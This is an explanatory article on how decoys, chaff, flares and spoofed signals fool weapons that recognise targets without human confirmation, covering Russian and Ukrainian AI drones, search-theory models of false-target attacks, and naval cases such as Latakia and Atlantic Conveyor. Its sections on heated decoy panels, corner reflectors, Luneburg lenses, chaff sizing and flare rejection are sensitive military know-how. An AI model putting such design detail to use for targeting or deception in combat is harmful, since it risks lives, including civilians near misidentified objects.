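# Decoys, spoofing and adversarial patterns against weapons that recognise targets without human confirmation

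## Which weapons recognise targets without asking anyone?

Most guided weapons depend on a person to choose what they hit. An operator watches video from the weapon, or a planner enters coordinates before launch, and the electronics steer. A smaller group carries software that searches camera, infrared or radar data for certain kinds of object and attacks what it finds. The idea is older than modern neural networks. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives on radar transmitters whose pulses match a list in its memory. A computer costing a few hundred dollars can now pick vehicles or fuel tanks out of ordinary video, and both sides in the Russia-Ukraine war are trying such computers in cheap attack drones.

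A weapon's recogniser is the onboard software that finds objects in sensor data and assigns them to classes such as truck or tank. The link is the radio, satellite or fibre connection between the weapon and its operator. Here, a weapon is unsupervised when nobody can confirm or stop its attack. This differs from unsupervised machine learning, which means training without labels. Armies have fooled human observers with dummy tanks and camouflage since the First World War. They can also try to fool a recogniser, and an unsupervised weapon has no operator who might notice the trick.

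### One camera frame, from lens to attack

The Russian V2U attack drone reportedly runs a trained copy of YOLOv5, a free object-detection network first released in 2020. The claim comes from *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

The camera delivers a frame, and the software shrinks it to a standard size, commonly 640 by 640 pixels. The network makes one pass over the pixels and puts out 25,200 candidate boxes. Each box comes with a position and size, an estimate that it contains any object at all, and a further estimate for every class on the network's list. The score for a class is the product of the two estimates:

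score(truck) = P(object) × P(truck, given an object)

A truck on an open road might get 0.95 × 0.92, or about 0.87. Nearly all the other boxes score close to zero. The software discards every box that scores below the confidence threshold, which is the minimum score for the weapon to treat a detection as a target. It then merges the remaining boxes that overlap. The weapon also needs a rule for choosing one target from these detections, such as taking the highest score or the class highest on a priority list. A tracker then keeps the box on the object from frame to frame while the autopilot steers toward it.

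A supervised weapon shows the detection box on an operator's screen before the attack begins, and the operator can decline. On an unsupervised weapon, only the confidence threshold determines whether the attack goes ahead, unless the designers have added other checks.

The recogniser can make two kinds of error. It can accept a false target, which is any object it wrongly takes for a target, such as a decoy the enemy built to fool it or a harmless bus. It can also miss a real target. Changing the threshold makes one error less likely and the other more likely, as these invented scores show.

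| Object in view | Score as "truck" | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army truck on open road | 0.87 | attack | attack | attack |
| Plywood decoy truck | 0.78 | attack (error) | attack (error) | ignore |
| Army truck under netting | 0.41 | attack | ignore (error) | ignore (error) |
| Farm shed | 0.33 | attack (error) | ignore | ignore |

No threshold classifies all four correctly, because the decoy scores higher than the netted truck. Even if designers tune the threshold carefully on test footage, the enemy controls much of what is in front of the camera and can raise the scores of worthless objects and lower those of valuable ones.

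The network learns to produce these scores from examples. People collect thousands of images, draw a box round each object and type in its class. During training the network predicts the labels, a formula measures how far each prediction is from the human label, and the training program adjusts the network's millions of internal numbers to reduce the error. After enough rounds the network responds to whatever patterns separated the classes in those images, which may include the road under the trucks as well as the trucks. The public version of YOLOv5 covers eighty everyday classes, including car, bus and truck but not tank, so a weapon builder has to train it further on military images. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the training examples, which might be a tank under a home-made metal roof or a familiar vehicle in the first snow of the year. The network still computes a score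 for it, and that score is not guaranteed to be low. For the same reason, a score of 0.87 does not mean an 87 per cent chance that the object is a truck.

A weapon can also classify a vehicle correctly and still hit the wrong target. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* (2025) points out that armoured vehicles and howitzers look distinctive on a battlefield, so software can easily learn to recognise them. But both armies move many of their soldiers in civilian cars and vans. To tell a van in military use from a civilian one, the software would have to see uniformed soldiers climbing in.

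### Who picks the object

A pilot flies a remotely controlled drone by its video until impact, so the link has to hold to the last second. With terminal lock-on, a person picks the target and the weapon then follows it alone for the last stretch of flight, so the link no longer has to hold until impact. With fully independent selection, people choose an area or a route and the classes of object to attack, and the software selects the individual target.

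*Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), an investigation of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons by Ukraine's Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, sets out a parallel vocabulary used in policy debates. With a human in the loop, the system may find and track objects, but an operator decides whether to attack. With a human on the loop, the system can attack by itself while an operator watches and may step in. With a human out of the loop, nobody can step in. Keeping a human on the loop requires a working link. If the link fails and the weapon has no instruction to abort, the human is out of the loop, however the manual describes the system.

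These arrangements differ very little in hardware. According to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, following an object that an operator has chosen takes roughly the computing power of a Raspberry Pi 4, a hobbyist's computer the size of a credit card. Detecting and classifying possible targets takes something closer to the Jetson Orin, a more expensive but freely sold module that Nvidia designed for robots and machine vision. Removing the operator's confirmation after that requires no new technology.

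Jamming is the main reason for dropping human confirmation. A jammer drowns the radio signal in noise, and defenders tend to put jammers near whatever they want to protect. Hills and buildings also block the signal as a drone descends. The video therefore tends to fail at the end of the flight, when the operator needs it most. Terminal lock-on covers those last seconds, but only if the operator saw the target before losing the video, so a jammer with a longer reach defeats it by cutting the video earlier.

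Many designers have replaced the radio with an optical fibre that unspools behind the drone. The cable adds weight and cuts range and payload, as CSIS notes, and each fibre drone still occupies one operator. A drone that needs no link gives a jammer nothing to attack. It can also hunt moving vehicles far behind the front, where a supervised weapon would need a satellite network or a chain of relays to send back its video. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN add the economic argument that even if the algorithms are wrong 25 per cent of the time, using enough drones makes up for the errors. This argument does not account for people near objects that are attacked by mistake.

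### What is in use, and how good the evidence is

Of the weapons discussed here, Russia launches the Molniya in the largest numbers, and it does not recognise targets. Volunteers first built this fixed-wing attack drone in garages from foam and plywood, at a reported cost of about $300. CSIS describes its standard guidance as terminal lock-on. The operator designates a target, and the onboard computer follows a contrasting, moving object in the camera image and corrects the flight path, even if the link drops. The computer does not classify the object as a truck or a tank. To have the drone aimed at a decoy from the start, an enemy therefore has to fool the operator. Every mass-produced variant carries this guidance, and Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025 alone.

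In the same month, Russia launched around 400 Lancets, more sophisticated attack drones each costing roughly $50,000. The Lancet shows why manufacturers' claims about autonomy need checking. Its manufacturer, ZALA Aero, has advertised strikes on fast Ukrainian naval drones as the result of improved automatic guidance, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's.

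The V2U is a better candidate for a weapon that selects its own targets. It carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and a Jetson Orin computer, and Ukraine's military intelligence directorate said in June 2025 that it could search for and select targets by itself. At that time an operator could also fly it manually. Calibre Defence reported that the drone had a modem for LTE, the mobile-phone data standard, and a Ukrainian SIM card, so its traffic ran over Ukraine's own phone network. V2Us that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 still had the modem, but those from October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication, according to CSIS.

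That missing part is strong physical evidence that nobody could have supervised the later drones, but weaker evidence of how they choose targets. CSIS describes the recognition as relying on contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". This seems inconsistent with the report that the drone runs YOLOv5, a network that outputs classes and scores. In June 2025, Calibre Defence could not establish what the V2U's makers had trained it to attack.

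On 24 May 2025 a Ukrainian commentator who posts on Telegram as Serhii Flash described seven V2U drones forming a circle above the village of Velykyi Burluk, then diving toward cars and people in the market. The episode is often cited as proof that the V2U operates independently, and CSIS interprets it as autonomous target selection and even as a decision by the group. That may be right, but the behaviour alone does not rule out an operator, because V2Us recovered over the following two months had modems.

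The best-documented case is the strike on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when a drone exploded near a gas station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. The drone was a Molniya, though plainly not one with the standard guidance. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the exiled Russian outlet's summary of a New York Times investigation, lists the grounds for thinking it autonomous. The Molniyas that struck the city had video cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found Jetson Orins inside the drones. The module from the drone that struck was unencrypted, so experts could view the terrain images that kept it on course and read code showing which kinds of target it had been trained to attack. (An enemy who can read that much also learns what to imitate.)

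People had chosen the gas station, and the software had to choose an object there. Its makers had reportedly trained it on propane tanks. According to The Insider, another exiled Russian outlet, the drone failed to get round a building near the gas station and blew up beside it, before reaching a tank. The deaths therefore resulted from a failure to avoid an obstacle, and provide almost no evidence of how accurately the software distinguishes propane tanks from other objects.

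The evidence for this account is incomplete. Reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones from the attack and photographed the modules, which Nvidia identified from the pictures as Jetson Orins. The wreck of the fatal drone does not appear in the article, and the interpretation of its code comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who are on one side of the war. Still, the lack of any antenna is hard to explain if a pilot was flying the drone by radio. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. The phrase "without a human in the loop" fits the choice of object better than the choice of place.

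A Ukrainian claim about an earlier attack has much weaker evidence behind it. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker, said that Ukrainian forces had sent out ten quadcopters in a "Terminator mode" about two years before, near the town of Chasiv Yar. He said the drones cut their links, searched for targets and attacked. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." There was no video, but the Ukrainians later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

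Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says confirmation is unlikely because Ukraine officially fields no system that selects and attacks targets without a person. The claim comes from one man in the drone business, who inferred the result from wreckage and bodies that other weapons could have left on the same stretch of front. Tom's Hardware therefore overstates the evidence when it calls the interview the most compelling yet of killing at the sole discretion of an AI.

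Other reports are thinner still:

- Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that its forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from them.
- Ukraine's Khartiia brigade flies Bumblebee drones that can pick a particular target out of a database and follow it, with a pilot or without one, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026). That leaves open whether a person approves the target first.
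- A Ukrainian major general credits the Shahed MS001, a Russian upgrade of an Iranian long-range drone, with recognising objects on board. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* has only that officer's account.
- Ukrainian intelligence found a Jetson Orin in Russia's S-71M Monokhrom cruise missile, as The Insider reported. A processor shows what a missile could compute, and leaves its actual software unknown.

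As late as November 2026, Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN were still citing Ukrainian intelligence for the claim that some Russian drones and cruise missiles choose their own targets.

Nobody has reported that a decoy, a false navigation signal or a misleading pattern drew any of these weapons to the wrong object. The lack of reports is weak evidence that it never happened. Small Wars Journal observes that a weapon without a data link may leave no operator log or video. The people who launched the ten quadcopters did not see what any of them did, so they would not have known if one had dived on a plywood truck.

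## What do false targets cost a weapon that cannot ask?

An unsupervised drone with one warhead destroys itself on the first object its recognition software classifies as a target. If that object is a plywood truck, the attacker loses the drone and any chance of it finding the real truck further on.

Search theory often deals with a milder problem. In *Some Search Problems with False Contacts*, the searcher investigates false contacts as it finds them. McCray (2017), in *Optimal semi-adaptive search with false targets*, considers work such as mine warfare, where a false target takes time to inspect again. The searcher in *Optimal Search Density for a Stationary Target Among Stationary False Targets* faces a problem closer to the drone's, because it must judge each contact at once and end the search at the first one it judges to be the target.

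Researchers at the Air Force Institute of Technology, the US Air Force's graduate school in Ohio, applied this kind of reasoning to weapons. American military laboratories were then developing "wide area search munitions", small flying weapons meant to find and attack vehicles on their own. The usual measure of a munition was the chance that one shot kills its target. According to Rosario's *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic* (2007), David Jacques and Robert Leblanc set out in 1998 to replace that measure because it doesn't account for the difficulty of first searching tens of square kilometres.

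### One warhead and one sweep

The weapon flies over an area once, at constant speed, and covers no ground twice. One real target sits somewhere in the area, with every spot equally likely. False targets lie scattered at random. Four quantities describe the situation:

- A is the area in square kilometres.
- α is the average number of false targets per square kilometre, so the weapon can expect αA of them in the whole area.
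- z is the probability that the recogniser accepts a false target when the sensor passes over it.
- p is the probability that the recogniser accepts the real target when the sensor passes over it.

The weapon attacks whatever the recogniser accepts, and the attack ends the flight. After a rejection it flies on.

Suppose the weapon has swept *a* square kilometres when it comes to the real target. It gets that far only if the recogniser has accepted no false target on the way. In a thin strip of ground the chance of accepting one is zα times the strip's area. Multiplying together the chances of getting through all the strips gives e^(−zαa). Since the target may lie anywhere along the sweep, the next step is to average this over every value of *a* from 0 to A:

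(1/A) ∫₀ᴬ e^(−zαa) da = (1 − e^(−zαA)) / (zαA)

The recogniser must then accept the real target, which brings in p:

P(real) = p (1 − e^(−zαA)) / (zαA)

The weapon attacks nothing at all if it gets through the whole area without accepting a false target and also misses the real one. That has probability (1 − p)e^(−zαA). Whatever probability remains belongs to attacks on false targets:

P(false) = 1 − P(real) − (1 − p)e^(−zαA)

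*Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) gives the same two formulas with different symbols. It uses P_TR for p, 1 − P_FTR for z, and z for the total probability of attacking a false target. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) uses η for the density of false targets and α for the product written zα here, which Jacques calls the false target attack rate. He also multiplies the result by the chance that the warhead kills what it hits, a factor the figures below leave out.

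Take an area of 50 square kilometres, the size Jacques uses in his own illustration, with 0.1 false targets per square kilometre. The weapon can then expect five false targets. Let the recogniser accept the real target nine times in ten. These invented values of z show what the false targets do:

| Recogniser | Attacks the real target | Attacks a false target | Attacks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
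| z = 0.8 | 22% | 78% | under 1% |
| z = 0.4 | 39% | 60% | 1% |
| z = 0.1 | 71% | 23% | 6% |

With z at 0.8, a target's chance of being hit depends almost entirely on how soon the weapon reaches it. The chance is 90 per cent at the very start of the sweep, 12 per cent halfway through and below 2 per cent at the end.

Better recognition of real targets barely helps here. Raising p from 0.9 to 1 lifts the 22 per cent only to about 25 per cent, while cutting z to 0.1 more than triples it. Jacques calls the false target attack rate the most critical factor in the success of these weapons. He finds that, for an area of this size, success starts to fall rapidly once the rate passes 0.01 per square kilometre. The recogniser in the bottom row has exactly that rate, and the one in the top row has eight times that rate.

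A recogniser with respectable accuracy on single objects can therefore perform poorly over a whole flight. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN expected large numbers of drones to offset a 25 per cent error rate. If that rate means p = 0.75 and z = 0.25, a drone searching this area attacks the real target 43 per cent of the time and a false one 50 per cent of the time.

*Probability Modeling of Autonomous Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles (UCAVs)* (Kress, Baggesen and Gofer, 2006) gives similar numbers using a separately built model. In it, the drone circles over the area with no limit on fuel and examines objects in random order until it attacks one. If nothing shoots it down and it keeps no memory of what it has rejected, the formula for one real target among five false ones reduces to p/(p + 5z). That gives 18 per cent for z = 0.8 and 64 per cent for z = 0.1, a little worse than the single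 sweep. The number of targets affects the result only through the ratio of real to false ones.

### What a person on the link adds

Now let the weapon send each accepted object to an operator, who can veto the attack. Let r be the share of accepted false targets that the operator rejects, and v the share of accepted real targets that the operator vetoes by mistake. The operator turns z into z(1 − r) and p into p(1 − v), and nothing else in the model changes. Writing x for zαA, the value of the check is the gain in the chance of attacking the real target:

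Value = p(1 − v) (1 − e^(−(1−r)x)) / ((1 − r)x) − p (1 − e^(−x)) / x

An operator who rejects half the decoys and never vetoes a real target lowers z from 0.8 to 0.4, which raises the chance of hitting the real target from 22 to 39 per cent (the middle row of the table). If the operator also vetoes one real target in ten, that chance is 35 per cent. After a mistaken veto the weapon flies on and meets more decoys, so in this example attacks on false targets rise from 60 to 62 per cent.

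When decoys are very plentiful, the exponential terms are close to zero, and the check multiplies the chance of success by about (1 − v)/(1 − r), a proportional gain of (r − v)/(1 − r). The numerator is the share of decoys the operator rejects minus the share of real targets the operator wrongly vetoes, so an operator who rejected both equally often would add nothing.

When there are few decoys, the operator has to be more careful not to veto real targets. For z = 0.8, an operator who rejects half the decoys can wrongly veto up to 43 per cent of real targets before the check starts to reduce hits. For z = 0.1, the limit is only 11 per cent, because the weapon would usually have reached the real target anyway. Jacques found a similar crossover when a second munition did the checking.

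Another reason to want a check is that it reduces attacks on false targets. Even at the 43 per cent limit, where the operator adds no hits on the real target, these attacks fall from 78 to 71 per cent. If some of the false targets are buses or houses, that reduction may matter more than the hits.

The formula also shows that a smaller search area can substitute for the operator. The result depends only on the product zαA, so halving the area has the same effect as rejecting half the decoys, provided the target is still inside the smaller area. An enemy can cancel the operator's effect by deploying twice as many decoys, which brings the supervised weapon back to 22 per cent.

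Estimating r is hard because it must be measured only on decoys that have already fooled the recogniser, and those may also be the most likely to fool a person. An operator who spots 90 per cent of all decoys could still have an r close to zero if the remaining 10 per cent are the only ones that fool the recogniser. The value of one-half used here is an assumption, not a measurement of human performance.

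### Where to set the threshold

Designers can also lower z without a person, by raising the confidence threshold, though p then falls too. Engineers plot the pairs of p and z that a given sensor can reach, one pair for each threshold, and call the curve a receiver operating characteristic. Kish and colleagues use this one:

z = p / (c − (c − 1)p)

c measures how well the sensor and its software separate real targets from false ones. At c = 1, the sensor and software cannot tell the two apart, and z equals p at any threshold. Rosario notes that a better sensor or a slower flight raises c. Kish and colleagues set c at 100 and the expected number of false targets at 25. The top two rows below are their results, and the bottom row follows from their formulas.

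| Threshold | p | z | Attacks the real target | Attacks a false target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enough to cap false attacks at 20% | 0.563 | 0.013 | 48% | 20% |
| Best for hitting the real target | 0.723 | 0.025 | 54% | 32% |
| Loose | 0.900 | 0.083 | 38% | 61% |

A weapon that recognises nine real targets in ten hits the real target less often than one that recognises seven in ten, because its looser threshold makes it more likely to attack a decoy first. Moving from the best setting to the strict one lowers the success rate by about five percentage points and removes more than a third of the false attacks, which seems worthwhile for anyone who cares what the false targets are.

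Having several real targets makes the task much easier. In another example, five real targets are expected among fifty false ones, and hitting any real target counts as a success. At the best fixed threshold, the weapon attacks a real target 79 per cent of the time and a false one 16 per cent of the time.

A fixed threshold applies the same standard throughout the flight, even though attacking a decoy early gives up the rest of the search, when near the end there is almost none left to lose. The best schedule therefore starts strict and loosens during the flight, until the weapon treats every object it detects as a target. Kish and colleagues call this ending "go for broke".

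Rosario calculates that the weapon should accept everything during the final fraction ln(c/(c − 1))/(αA) of the flight. With c at 100 and 25 expected false targets, this is 0.04 per cent of the flight, or less than a second of a half-hour search, although the threshold falls gradually before then. Varying the threshold gains very little, because Kish and colleagues found the best schedule at most 3.4 per cent better than the best fixed threshold.

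The schedule also rests on the value judgement that an unused weapon is wasted and that attacking a false target does no harm beyond the loss of the weapon. Rosario points out that a false target could be a hospital. Like Kish and colleagues, he addresses this by capping the total probability of a false attack before looking for the best schedule. As the cap tightens, the schedule flattens until it is nearly a fixed threshold again.

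The gain is larger when planners roughly know where the target is. In Kish and colleagues' model, the weapon searches outward from the target's most likely position to a distance of ten standard deviations. With false attacks capped at 20 per cent, a weapon using the best fixed threshold reaches the target less than 6 per cent of the time, because its recogniser has to reject almost everything throughout the search. A schedule that switches the recogniser off beyond a certain distance does far better. As they acknowledge, this mostly amounts to learning how far out to search, and a planner could get much of the benefit by choosing a smaller circle.

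### Decoys that somebody has placed

Rosario describes two tests of this theory by fellow students. One simulated flight in detail over randomly scattered false targets and got success rates close to the calculated ones. The other used a remote-controlled car whose camera had to tell larger coloured shapes from smaller ones. These tests support the calculations, but neither included an opponent, and the assumption an opponent is most likely to break is that false targets are scattered at random.

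An enemy who can guess the direction of approach will put the decoys on that side. If the weapon meets all of them before the real target, the averaging step drops out of the derivation and the chance of hitting the real target becomes p·e^(−zαA). In the example with z = 0.8, that chance falls from 22 per cent to under 2 per cent with the same number of decoys. For the better recogniser, with z = 0.1, it falls from 71 to 55 per cent.

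Kish and colleagues allow the density of false targets to vary from place to place, but someone has to know how it varies. Rosario expects planners to estimate the number of false targets from ordinary battlefield intelligence, and advises them to overestimate it when in doubt. This is sound advice if there are more decoys than expected, because the weapon still stays under its cap on false attacks, but it doesn't protect against more convincing decoys.

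Testers measure c by flying the sensor over a range with representative false targets, but the enemy can build a decoy that was not on the range. If a new decoy matches the real target in everything the recogniser measures, c is 1 for that decoy and raising the threshold no longer helps. With five such decoys expected in the area, the weapon can do no better than attack the first apparent target it meets, which is the real one about 20 per cent of the time.

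When several weapons are sent to offset the effect of decoys, their chances of success cannot be combined as if the outcomes were independent. For three weapons with a 22 per cent chance each, that method gives a 53 per cent chance that at least one attacks the real target. Jacques shows that this is wrong because it assumes the decoys and the target are in new positions for each weapon, when in fact they stay where they were. In one of his simulated cases, two munitions succeeded 20 per cent of the time when they flew the same path and 26 per cent when they flew it from opposite ends, because a target late on one munition's path is early on the other's.

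The recognisers' mistakes are not independent either. Jacques imagines three kinds of harmless object, which make up 60, 10 and 30 per cent of the total. The software accepts them with probabilities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 respectively, for an average probability of 0.1. An object that one munition has accepted probably belongs to one of the more deceptive kinds, so the chance that a second munition also accepts it rises to 0.145.

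That increase is modest because the three kinds are fairly similar, and decoys could differ much more. An average z of 0.8 might mean that four designs in five fool the recogniser every time and the fifth never does. A second copy of the recogniser would then be certain to accept any decoy that had fooled the first. Kress and colleagues treat every look as independent, so a drone that missed the real target may recognise it on the next pass. Two copies of one network, viewing the same object from the same angle in the same light, are probably closer to certain agreement than to independence.

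This weakens the argument that enough drones make up for the errors. Larger numbers compensate for independent mistakes, but when every copy of a drone mistakes the same decoy design for a target, extra drones help mainly by using up the decoys, one drone per decoy destroyed. A decoy that still looks like a truck after being hit can draw another drone.

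## How do decoys copy what a sensor looks for?

A decoy, whether an object or a signal, can be mistaken for a real target even if it is a poor copy in most respects. A sensor receives only an object's signature, meaning its shape, heat, radar echo, radio emissions or sound, and the recogniser uses a limited set of features from that signature. If a decoy matches a truck in all of those features, no threshold can separate the two. The weapon can distinguish a hollow decoy with no engine from a real truck only if those differences change something it measures.

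### Shape, shadow and heat

From a distance, a camera records little detail of a vehicle. If a camera has a 40-degree field of view and its software shrinks the picture to 640 pixels across, a truck 7 metres long spans about 6 pixels at one kilometre and about 62 at 100 metres. Even at 100 metres, one pixel covers 11 centimetres, so door handles and the grain of a decoy's plywood disappear. A decoy builder has to get the proportions, colours and large dark areas right, but finer detail matters only when the weapon is very close.

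Height matters too, because it produces a shadow. With the sun 30 degrees above the horizon, a truck 3 metres high casts a shadow just over 5 metres long. A full-size dummy's shadow matches the truck's all day. A picture on flat ground casts no shadow, and a painted shadow is right at only one time of day.

In March 2026, during American and Israeli strikes on Iran, images spread online of fighter jets painted on an Iranian airfield, one of them apparently bombed. Islam's *Image claiming U.S. struck painted fighter jets at an Iranian base* identified a watermark from Google's AI tools in one of these images. Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral “Satellite” Images* also concluded that the images were AI-generated and found no Iranian confirmation, though Iran has used physical decoys such as mock missile launchers. The images are therefore not evidence that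 paint has fooled a weapon.

A thermal imager records infrared radiation. A surface emits εσT⁴ watts per square metre, where T is its temperature in kelvins, σ is a physical constant and ε describes how well the material radiates. An engine cover at 37 °C emits about 31 per cent more than ground at 17 °C with the same ε. A recogniser trained on thermal images of tanks can learn where they are warm, mostly over the engine, at the exhaust and, after a drive, along the tracks. A plywood decoy lacks this pattern and cools soon after sunset, while thick armour stays warm for hours.

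Builders can put heated panels in the right places and leave the rest of the dummy cold, but the panels need a lot of power. Keeping two square metres of panel 20 degrees warmer than the air takes very roughly 600 watts in a light breeze, enough to empty an ordinary car battery in little more than an hour. A decoy that has to stand in a field for a week needs a generator and someone to refuel it.

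### Flares and the wrong kind of flare

Heat-seeking missiles also use infrared radiation, and the early ones steered toward the strongest source in view. A burning flare outshines a jet engine, so a pilot could draw the missile away by releasing one in time. Engineers responded by making the seeker compare emissions at two wavelengths. If both sources behave as ideal radiators, a tailpipe at 900 kelvins emits about 0.6 times as much at 2 micrometres as at 4, while a flare at 2,300 kelvins emits about 5.5 times as much. The seeker can reject any source whose ratio is too high. It can also reject a source that slows down abruptly, as a flare does when it leaves the aircraft.

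Rejection rules of this kind depend on the flares the engineers had available. John Manclark, who had commanded the US Air Force's secret squadron of Soviet-built fighters, later recalled trials in 1987 of the AIM-9P, an American missile with protection against flares. The missile ignored American flares and flew to the target, but dirty, irregular Soviet flares drew it off because they differed in brightness, burn time and separation from the aircraft. The cruder flares worked better because they were out-of-distribution inputs for the missile. Manclark gave no counts, so his account provides no success rate.

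Combat results are even harder to interpret. In June 2017 an American pilot over Syria fired a newer missile, the AIM-9X, at a Syrian Su-22 and missed. Press reports credited the Su-22's flares, but the pilot, Michael Tremel, later said that he had lost sight of the smoke trail and had no idea what happened to the missile.

### Small objects with large echoes

Radar engineers express the strength of an object's echo as its radar cross-section, in square metres. This is the area of an imaginary object that would return the same echo if it scattered the radar's waves equally in all directions. A real object that sends the waves straight back can have a cross-section hundreds of times its own size.

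The simplest way to copy a target's radar echo is with a corner reflector, three metal plates that meet at right angles like the inside corner of a box. A wave arriving in the direction (x, y, z) bounces off each plate in turn. Each bounce reverses one component, so the wave leaves in the direction (−x, −y, −z), back to the radar. The corner works over a wide range of angles, whereas a single flat plate would have to face the radar squarely. For triangular plates whose edges meeting at the corner have length a, and radar waves of length λ, the greatest radar cross-section is 4πa⁴/(3λ²).

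A Luneburg lens does the same job from an even wider range of directions. It is a ball of layered material in which radio waves travel slowest at the centre. The layers bend the incoming waves until they meet at a point on the far surface, and a metal coating there reflects them back along their path. With radius r, its greatest cross-section is 4π³r⁴/λ². These formulas give the following values for ideal reflectors:

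| Reflector | 3 cm waves | 10 cm waves |
|---|---|---|
| Corner reflector with 50 cm edges | 291 m² | 26 m² |
| Luneburg lens 20 cm across | 14 m² | 1.2 m² |
| Luneburg lens 30 cm across | 70 m² | 6.3 m² |

For a radar with 3-centimetre waves, the 20-centimetre ball returns an echo about 440 times as large as its outline would suggest. A radar with longer waves receives a much weaker echo from the same ball, so the decoy's builder has to know roughly which radar it will face.

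Chaff is a cloud of metal strips cut to about half the radar's wavelength, the length at which they resonate. Against a radar with a 3-centimetre wavelength, each strip has an average radar cross-section of little more than one square centimetre, but a million of them can add up to about 135 square metres if they spread out enough not to block one another. The cloud drifts and sinks. British and American destroyers also carry an inflatable corner reflector that can float for up to three hours.

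### Fifty missiles at Israeli boats, two at a British fleet

Israel's navy expected to face the Styx, a Soviet-built anti-ship missile that found its target with its own radar. The navy's chief electronics officer, Ḥerut Tzemaḥ, devised electronic countermeasures and recommended chaff rockets as a backup, according to Mosaic's *How Israel Spirited Five Boats Out of France and Transformed Naval Warfare* (2020). His work relied on guesses about the missile that only combat could test.

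On the first night of the October 1973 war, four Israeli missile boats met three Syrian ones off the port of Latakia. The Syrians fired first, from too far away for the Israelis to fire back. The Israelis launched chaff and transmitted false radar signals. According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, an operator guided Israel's Gabriel missile to its target, but Syria's Styx missile had no operator guiding it after launch.

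Syrian and Egyptian boats fired more than 50 Styx missiles during the war, and none hit its intended target, according to *Orit*, an article published by the maritime security centre CIMSEC. If the shots had been independent, a true hit rate above 6 per cent would have produced no hits less than one time in twenty. But they were not really independent, because every missile had much the same seeker and met much the same defence. The Israelis also used the chaff together with jamming, so its separate effect is unknown.

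*An Analysis of the Historical Effectiveness of Anti-Ship Cruise Missiles* (Schulte, 1994) concluded that these missiles became more successful in combat between 1967 and 1991, according to a summary by the Center for Maritime Strategy.

CIMSEC's count covers intended targets, but a missile that misses one keeps flying. On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine pilots released Exocet missiles about 30 miles from a group of British ships and turned for home. An Exocet flew under gyroscopic control toward coordinates supplied by the aircraft. According to *The Exocet Threat*, it switched on its own radar only about five miles from the expected target. The pilots could not correct its course after launch, and chaff could not divert it until its radar was on.

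Brooks (2022), in *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?*, reconstructs the attack from ships' logs, official papers and witnesses. The pilots probably aimed at the aircraft carrier Hermes. The frigate Ambuscade, which lay between the pilots and Hermes, fired chaff to one side of the missiles' path. Navies call this distraction, because it offers a false target before the missile has locked on to a real one. Hermes fired chaff for seduction, which means drawing off a missile that has already locked on. In Brooks's account, the missiles probably locked on to a chaff cloud for a moment, flew through it and began a new search.

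Two large ships then lay ahead of the missiles. Hermes had turned her bow to them, which reduced her echo. The container ship Atlantic Conveyor, which had no chaff launchers, was supposed to turn her stern to them for the same reason. Instead, on Hermes's orders, she steered 040 degrees, at right angles to the missiles' path, which exposed her whole side. The missiles veered toward her. Twelve people died, and Hansard (1982), the record of the British parliament, lists three Chinook and six Wessex helicopters among the lost cargo.

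Brooks suspects that somebody garbled the order. A turn of 40 degrees to port would have put the ship on a course of 130 degrees, with her stern to the missiles. The British commander, Admiral Woodward, wrote in his war diary that using merchant ships as spare targets was "probably not such a good idea" unless they had chaff. But he told Brooks that he would never have authorised the turn.

The government's statement in Hansard (1983) supports the outline. It says that British ships fired chaff, and that the missiles failed to acquire a warship and locked on to Atlantic Conveyor at the edge of their search area. The details are less certain. Brooks had served as an officer on Atlantic Conveyor and collected many of the recollections thirty years or more after the event. The lock on the chaff is his inference, and radar operators aboard Hermes thought at one point that the missiles had locked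 on to their own ship. *F47 HMS Coventry MV Atlantic Conveyor sunk* reports that only one missile hit and that the fate of the other is unclear.

None of these versions fits the search model, in which a weapon destroys itself on the first false target it attacks. Chaff gives a missile nothing solid to hit, so a missile diverted from one ship can still have enough fuel and time to find another. Defenders therefore also have to consider what else is within its reach. A person watching the Exocet's radar might not have prevented the result, since a container ship seen side-on and a carrier seen bow-on both appear only as large echoes.

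### False transmitters and banging pipes

Some weapons home in on signals that the target sends out, such as the Harpy, which carries a list of radar pulses to match. A decoy for such a weapon is a transmitter that sends pulses of the right frequency, length and spacing from a place where an explosion would do little harm. It does not need to look like a radar vehicle. It can also be much less powerful than the radar, because the radar's main beam points elsewhere most of the time and a weapon approaching from the side mainly receives the weak signal that leaks outside that beam. If the crew switches off the real radar while the decoy keeps transmitting, the decoy is the only source that still matches the list.

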